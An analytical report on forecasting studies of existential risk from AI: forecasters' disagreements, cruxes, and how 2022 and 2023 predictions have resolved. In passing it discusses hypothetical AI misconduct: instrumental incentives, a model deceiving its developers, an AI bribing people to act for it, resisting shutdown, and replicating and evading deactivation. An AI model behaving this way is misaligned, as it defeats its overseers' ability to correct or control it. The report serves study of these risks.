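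Six questions had no value for the median person in either group. One was whether there would be at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models in different fields independently showing instrumental incentives. The concerned group thought this 65% likely and the skeptics 14%. Ume, a concerned participant, thought such examples would be easy to produce. Gus, a skeptic, expected them to appear but thought they would only make people less willing to trust AI to act independently. If the skeptics' main problem were that they had never grasped instrumental incentives, published examples should have been able to change their minds. But the skeptics who mattered most to the median wanted to see the incentives cause real trouble.

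Other questions failed for more ordinary reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a public package of the study's data and code, describes Eve, who gave a 15% chance that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030. She put the risk from AI at 3% whether or not this happened, so the question's value of information (VOI) was zero for her. People can disagree about the near future without that affecting their disagreement about AI.

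These results are evidence against the idea that different short-term forecasts explain most of the dispute, at least for the questions the study tried. Participants didn't say how they would react if several surprising things happened together, so a combination of events could close more of the gap than any single event. Better questions may also exist. Even each person's own best question was far from one that would settle the matter, with a median VOI of about 5% of the maximum in the concerned group and nearly 10% in the skeptical group.

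### Disagreement about the longer term

Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, which Gates's interviewees often disputed. The skeptics' median probability was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%. Doubt that anyone will build powerful AI therefore can't explain why their estimates of catastrophe were so far apart.

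The concerned group's median forecast was that AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics' median was 2450. Three skeptics said this would never happen. The skeptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, as happened with self-driving cars, and that machines would take longer to acquire physical skills than mental ones. They also gave a median chance of 20% that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

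The concerned participants replied that AI wouldn't need robots, because it could act through computer systems or get people to do things for it, by bribery if necessary. They also expected AI to speed up AI research, so the step from human-level systems to far more capable ones would be short. Both sides could state the point in dispute, which was how fast this would happen, so it counts as real disagreement by the standards set out at the start.

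At one participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI or its misuse, including extinction, a halving of the human population, and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
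| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The rows don't add up because each figure is a separate median.) The concerned group expected the danger to come this century or probably not at all. The skeptics estimated roughly the same risk per year before 2100 as in the century after. Over a thousand years, the two groups' estimates were surprisingly close. Many skeptics also considered their own estimates alarming, and one of them, Gus, wrote that for his side "a 1% risk is a high risk".

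But the two groups may be agreeing about different dangers. The skeptics gave a 4% chance that people misusing AI would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 2%. This could account for much of the skeptics' 7.6%. It would include a dictator using obedient AI to make everyone miserable, which is unrelated to the risk argument. The groups disagreed most about the outcome to which the argument applies most directly, AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100. The concerned group put the chance of this at 12%, and the skeptics at 0.02%. For extinction caused by people misusing AI, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%.

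The two groups still disagreed widely when the question didn't depend on whether a few people would survive in remote places. The concerned group gave a median probability of 32% that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the skeptics gave 1%. The skeptics considered this much more likely than an existential catastrophe.

### Why an AI would harm people

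Much of this gap came from different views about what goals a capable AI would have. Some skeptics argued that only a few of the huge number of goals an AI could have would involve getting rid of people. This only partly answers the risk argument, because instrumental incentives could make an AI dangerous even if its goal had nothing to do with people. Xander made this point, writing that an AI could find another use for the atoms people are made of.

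Other skeptics had better answers. Ash pointed out that violence puts whoever uses it at risk and uses up their resources, which is why predators choose carefully when to attack. Blake thought an AI could make use of humanity without defeating it. Dean argued that deceiving people takes effort, so a deceptive system would probably perform worse than an honest one, and developers would catch it. All three accept that an AI would do whatever helps it reach its goal, but doubt that attacking or deceiving people would help.

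The concerned participants replied that limits on an AI's goals would be hard to specify well enough to remove the incentive. Stella added that someone would eventually build a system with an unlimited goal, and that safe systems might be too restricted to stop it. She also worried that a system trained on human behavior might imitate it without sharing the values behind it, then behave differently in a new situation. The two sides had found a premise they could both state but could not test in eight weeks. Most of the skeptics accepted that dangerous goals were possible but saw no compelling reason to think them likely.

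### Different ways of reasoning about the future

Rosenberg and colleagues also noticed disagreements that weren't specific to AI. The skeptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly and that long chains of events rarely go as a theory predicts. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals as humans, a more intelligent species, spread across the world. Both groups agreed that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, but the skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that humanity, after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, would soon end, while the concerned group thought it was that people would go on living safely beside machines smarter than themselves.

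Teshi, a concerned participant, thought the debate had the same problem that Lifland and Soares had raised with Carlsmith's premises, because skeptics multiplied the probabilities of the steps to extinction, concerned people did the same for survival, and each side got a low probability for the outcome it had broken into steps.

This explanation fits what the forecasters said about changing their minds. Among the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most valuable one for the skeptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and for the concerned group it was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. The researchers think the forecasters were probably treating their peers' views as a sign that important new evidence had appeared, not just planning to copy them. Even so, each group trusted the judgment of people like itself much more than that of people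 like its opponents.

The evidence for a general difference in worldview is weaker than the evidence about timelines and goals, because it comes mainly from the researchers' interpretation of what participants wrote about AI. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that nobody knows whether the concerned group also trusts long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If they trust such arguments only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. The tournament offers some support for a broader difference, since people who were more worried about AI were also more worried about pandemics and nuclear war, although being pessimistic about disasters in general is different from trusting theory in general.

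Another reader thought the difference might come from the positions themselves. Someone who expects the future to resemble the past can cite the past as evidence, while someone who expects a break has to explain why, usually with a theory that has several steps. On this view, the concerned participants don't particularly like such theories, and a skeptic defending an equally unprecedented forecast would argue the same way.

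A third reader accepted this but thought it didn't help the concerned side, because long and complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. This reader thought the failure to persuade the superforecasters was strong evidence that the argument wasn't good enough. It would be stronger evidence if the superforecasters had a record on questions like this one. Looking at past frequencies works well on the short-range questions they are known for, and the dispute is about whether it will keep working.

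### How far 22 people can represent the dispute

The researchers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% doesn't show how divided experts or forecasters are in general. This left out most people with estimates between 1% and 10%, including a typical respondent to AI Impacts' 2022 or 2023 survey. People with views this far apart may also be harder to persuade than most. These limitations are reasonable in a study of why a disagreement persists, since two people who both say 5% would have had little to argue about. But the result may not apply to a researcher who has never formed a firm opinion.

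Profession and opinion are also hard to separate, since most of the skeptics were superforecasters and none of the concerned group were recruited as such. The groups' different attitudes to theory might therefore come from their training, with one used to starting from past frequencies and the other to working with models of how AI could behave. Several concerned participants did have good forecasting records, which reduces the problem a little. A clearer comparison would include more concerned superforecasters and more skeptical AI researchers. The researchers who ran the study also suggested that the skeptics may be more conscientious, because they spent longer on each question and met more of their deadlines.

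The conditional forecasts were sometimes unstable. One question asked participants how likely they would consider existential catastrophe if AI had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The concerned group's median was 37% after about ten minutes, but 17% when the researchers asked again and suggested spending an hour. The researchers also discarded thirteen forecasts, 2% of the total, for being logically inconsistent. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies wouldn't change their estimates much, but several then lowered their estimates because governments were paying attention.

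Very small probabilities also cause problems. A skeptic at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising their estimate to 1%, so skeptics will see almost any single question as unimportant. Claire's estimate of one in a billion and another skeptic's 0.1% differ by a factor of a million, but probably no one can tell such probabilities apart by thinking about them. Yet the measure of disagreement between two people depends on which of these numbers a skeptic happens to write down.

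Some questions could also be read in different ways. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader found several definitions confusing and thought one criterion was much harder to meet than the others, since doing the same with a frontier model would take a team of human engineers. The researchers also point out that if a question asks whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may picture a system fighting off governments, while a skeptic may picture a harmless program that technically fits the description. The two would then give very different answers, even if they would react the same way to the same event.

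Participants may also have felt pressure to stick to their group's view. They joined in two opposing groups and argued on a shared forum, so their allies would have seen any large change in their estimates. The third reader of the summary thought this kind of bias was worse among AI safety researchers, who would be among the most important people in history if they were right. Superforecasters also have a reputation to protect, since they are known for not getting carried away by dramatic predictions. But pressure to stand firm doesn't explain why six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them.

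## Forecasts checked against later events

The tournament and the adversarial collaboration both produced short-term forecasts, some of which have since resolved. If the two sides disagree about existential catastrophe because they expect AI to develop differently, their short-term forecasts should differ too, and events should increasingly favor one side. If they disagree only about what happens once AI has far surpassed people, they could agree about everything up to 2030 and still disagree just as much about the risk.

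Groups can also disagree about near-term events that have little bearing on their estimates of the risk. Among the 2023 cruxes, the groups' medians differed most on whether the US government would, by 2030, require AI systems to be tested before deployment. The concerned group's median was 80% and the skeptics' was 10%, but Rosenberg and colleagues found that learning the answer wouldn't change the median person's estimate of the risk in either group. The outcome will therefore be a better test of how well each group understands American politics than of its views on AI risk.

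Someone can understand the risk argument and still make a bad forecast. So far, events have mainly tested the argument's premise that people will build highly capable systems, and forecasts of how soon they will.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares these answers with the forecasts from 2022. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome on four measures of AI progress.

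| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
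| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. They had expected the Olympiad medal in 2035 and the experts had expected it in 2030.

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The outcomes aren't independent, because the rapid improvement of language models is probably the main reason for all four. Counted as a single piece of evidence, they favor the experts by perhaps three to one. Multiplying the four ratios (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7) would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the outcomes were independent.

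Giving the experts more weight because of their benchmark forecasts needn't change anyone's estimate of the risk by much. Their median forecast for extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Someone who trusted both groups equally would average these to get 1.7%. Trusting the experts three times as much would raise the estimate to 2.3%, and trusting them completely would raise it only to 3%. Giving the experts more weight also assumes that skill at forecasting benchmarks carries over to forecasting extinction.

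The institute found no link between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. It divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. But the accuracy scores also cover energy, weapons and climate, so we can't tell from them whether the participants who were more accurate about AI were more worried about it.

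The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but not overall, because the superforecasters did better on other topics. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts did so by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

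Individual forecasters also did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. The result gives some support to skeptics who assume the world changes slowly, though assuming no change would have predicted the AI benchmark results poorly.

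The next large batch of forecasts can be checked in 2030. One is about whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%.

### Where the 2023 cruxes stand

Most of the cruxes from the adversarial collaboration can resolve "yes" early, but they usually can't resolve "no" until the 2030 deadline. As of October 2026, that deadline is more than four years away, so someone who expected a "no" can't yet claim to have been right.

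The crux about autonomous replication is whether METR, or a project with similar objectives, will conclude by 31 December 2030 that the most advanced models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". METR's widely quoted time horizons measure only the length of software tasks that a model can complete. In May 2026, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a human expert 3 hours and 6 minutes. A model would probably need to be good at long tasks to replicate itself, but a long time horizon isn't evidence that it can evade people who are trying to switch it off.

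Evaluators could also disagree about what counts as a yes. They may test the three abilities separately and in a sealed environment, and it is debatable whether success there means that a model could use all three in the real world. It is also unclear whether an AI company's own safety team counts as a project with similar objectives. Even a real incident with uncontrolled agents wouldn't be enough for a yes, because an evaluator would still have to reach the required conclusion about all three abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues also wrote fuller criteria, which may resolve some of these points.

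Several other cruxes have similar problems.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned, skeptics | What people could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The computing power needed for the best performance on a leading benchmark falls a hundredfold within a month | 15%, 2% | How much computing power a system used, if its developer doesn't publish the figure |
| Developers try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it displays "power-seeking behavior" | 30%, 5% | Whether behavior in a test counts, and whether pausing or retraining a system is disabling it |
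| AI is found to have autonomously and intentionally changed or heavily influenced a democratic election | 2%, 0.3% | Who has to make the finding, and how they would establish intention |
| An intergovernmental organization that includes the US and China promotes AI safety standards on a budget above $20 million, and alignment organizations think it understands existential risk | 25%, 15% | Which alignment organizations have to agree |

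Events in 2026 have come close to meeting some of the cruxes but haven't settled them. Anthropic voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, which some forecasters took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. But withholding a model isn't the same as disabling it, and a model can have dangerous capabilities without seeking power. On 12 June, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order restricts who can use the models, but the crux about regulation requires a rule on testing before deployment. Talks between the US and China also wouldn't by themselves create an intergovernmental organization.

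The skeptics said they would become much more worried if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. This doesn't seem to have happened by mid-2026, since forecasters were then still estimating when AI would first cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage.

The cruxes about other people's opinions depend on someone asking those people. A 2026 survey of different superforecasters can't show whether the median estimate among the tournament's superforecasters will reach 5% in 2030. If the named alignment researchers halve their estimates without telling anyone, the answer to that crux is still no.

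The crux about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental incentives is hard to judge because it is unclear what counts as a demonstration. Gus, a skeptic, had already reviewed a paper in 2023 that claimed to have one. Wesley, a concerned participant, considered his own forecast "essentially meaningless" because so much depended on who was judging.

### What a larger panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a much larger group every month. *Introducing LEAP*, its post announcing the three-year Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, says the institute recruited more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists computer scientists, economists and technologists among the experts, who are a broader group than the concerned participants of 2023.

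The table gives medians from two surveys in the spring of 2026. The first three rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and the last from its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that AGI exists | 80% | 80% |
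| If they do, the year when this happens | 2050 | 2047 |
| Year by which AI has an even chance of completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 |
| Chance that AI causes an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% |

AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. This demanding definition partly explains the late dates.

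On these questions, the superforecasters expect as much from AI as the experts do, or slightly more. In 2022, superforecasters expected less. But many of the current superforecasters probably weren't in the tournament, so the comparison doesn't show that the tournament's superforecasters changed their minds.

LEAP has better evidence of change for one question, which the same 264 experts and superforecasters answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between them by about half. Most changes were small. Among these people, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15%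 raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

Even these forecasts may be too low. When the survey opened on 20 April, METR's 80% time horizon stood at 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The Mythos result of 3 hours and 6 minutes came out on 8 May, before the survey closed.

### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

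For the risk of catastrophe, LEAP asked people to assume different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts gave these median probabilities that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
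|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The figures for 2100 are close to the medians from the 2022 tournament, which were about 2% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts, using the same threshold. The gap in 2022 would make sense if the superforecasters had been imagining something like the slow world and the AI experts something like the rapid one. But the similarity could be a coincidence, and different beliefs about speed can't fully explain the gap, because the two groups still disagreed widely in 2022 when they assumed that AGI would exist by 2070.

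The institute's summary of the 2026 results doesn't include the superforecasters' medians for this question, so it isn't clear how much of the gap remains. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether warning events would lead governments to act before a catastrophe became that large.

In November 2025, a critic pointed out another problem with how LEAP's first report presented the scenarios. The institute had asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose, at the end of 2030, slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI progress, rather than how likely each scenario was. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance.

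Two forecasters asked what share of the panel will call progress rapid can both answer 23% while disagreeing about how likely rapid progress is. One might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. The other might think there is a 23% chance of progress so rapid that the whole panel will agree on it, and that otherwise nobody will. It is therefore an error to read the 23% as the probability of rapid progress. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised both the report and the post after the forum user titotal discussed the error with it.

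The AGI question also depends on the panel's opinion, but its answer is a probability, the chance that more than half the panel will agree. Each forecast of catastrophe is conditional on a scenario, so it doesn't depend on how likely that scenario is. But combining these forecasts into an overall estimate would require the probability of each scenario, which the panel shares don't provide.

### What skeptics can still say

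The institute's summaries of the 2025 scoring and the 2026 surveys don't name anyone from the tournament or the collaboration who has revised their risk estimate because of these outcomes, though individuals may have done so elsewhere. LEAP's forecasters as a group now expect AI to have a larger impact, but that is a forecast of AI's importance, not its risk. Almost 70% of LEAP's superforecasters expect AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. AI researchers' median estimate of the risk also rose between AI Impacts' last two surveys, but neither survey included a question about why.

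The skeptics of 2023 weren't necessarily being stubborn if they kept a low estimate of the risk after underestimating AI, because they had said in advance that more capable AI would barely change it. They gave a 70% chance of a yes on a question about AI coding, compared with the concerned group's 65%, and their median estimate of existential catastrophe was 0.12% for either answer. They gave a 20% chance of a yes on a question about AI solving new mathematical problems, compared with the concerned group's 10%. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.12% if the answer was yes and 0.10% if it was no.

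They had also given a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100. If catastrophe requires such AI and the rest of their view stays the same, becoming certain that it will arrive would raise their estimate of the risk by only a ninth, from 0.12% to about 0.13%. Someone who doubts that an AI would want to harm people, or that it could kill everyone, can admit to being badly wrong about benchmarks and still have those doubts.

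But the speed of progress may affect the other premises too. LEAP's experts put the risk by 2100 five times higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, so a skeptic who now expects rapid progress needs a reason to think society will still have time to correct mistakes. Rosenberg, Hadshar and their co-authors left open how much people should revise their estimates for 2100 if one side proves mostly right about 2030.

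James, one of the skeptics, thought AGI was much harder than experts believed and would take longer. He also wrote that his view of the risk would be "substantially different" for the 22nd century or later, because there would be more time for superhuman AI to arrive, become misaligned and try to kill everyone. By his own reasoning, he should raise his estimate for this century if he now expects such AI decades sooner than he did in 2023.
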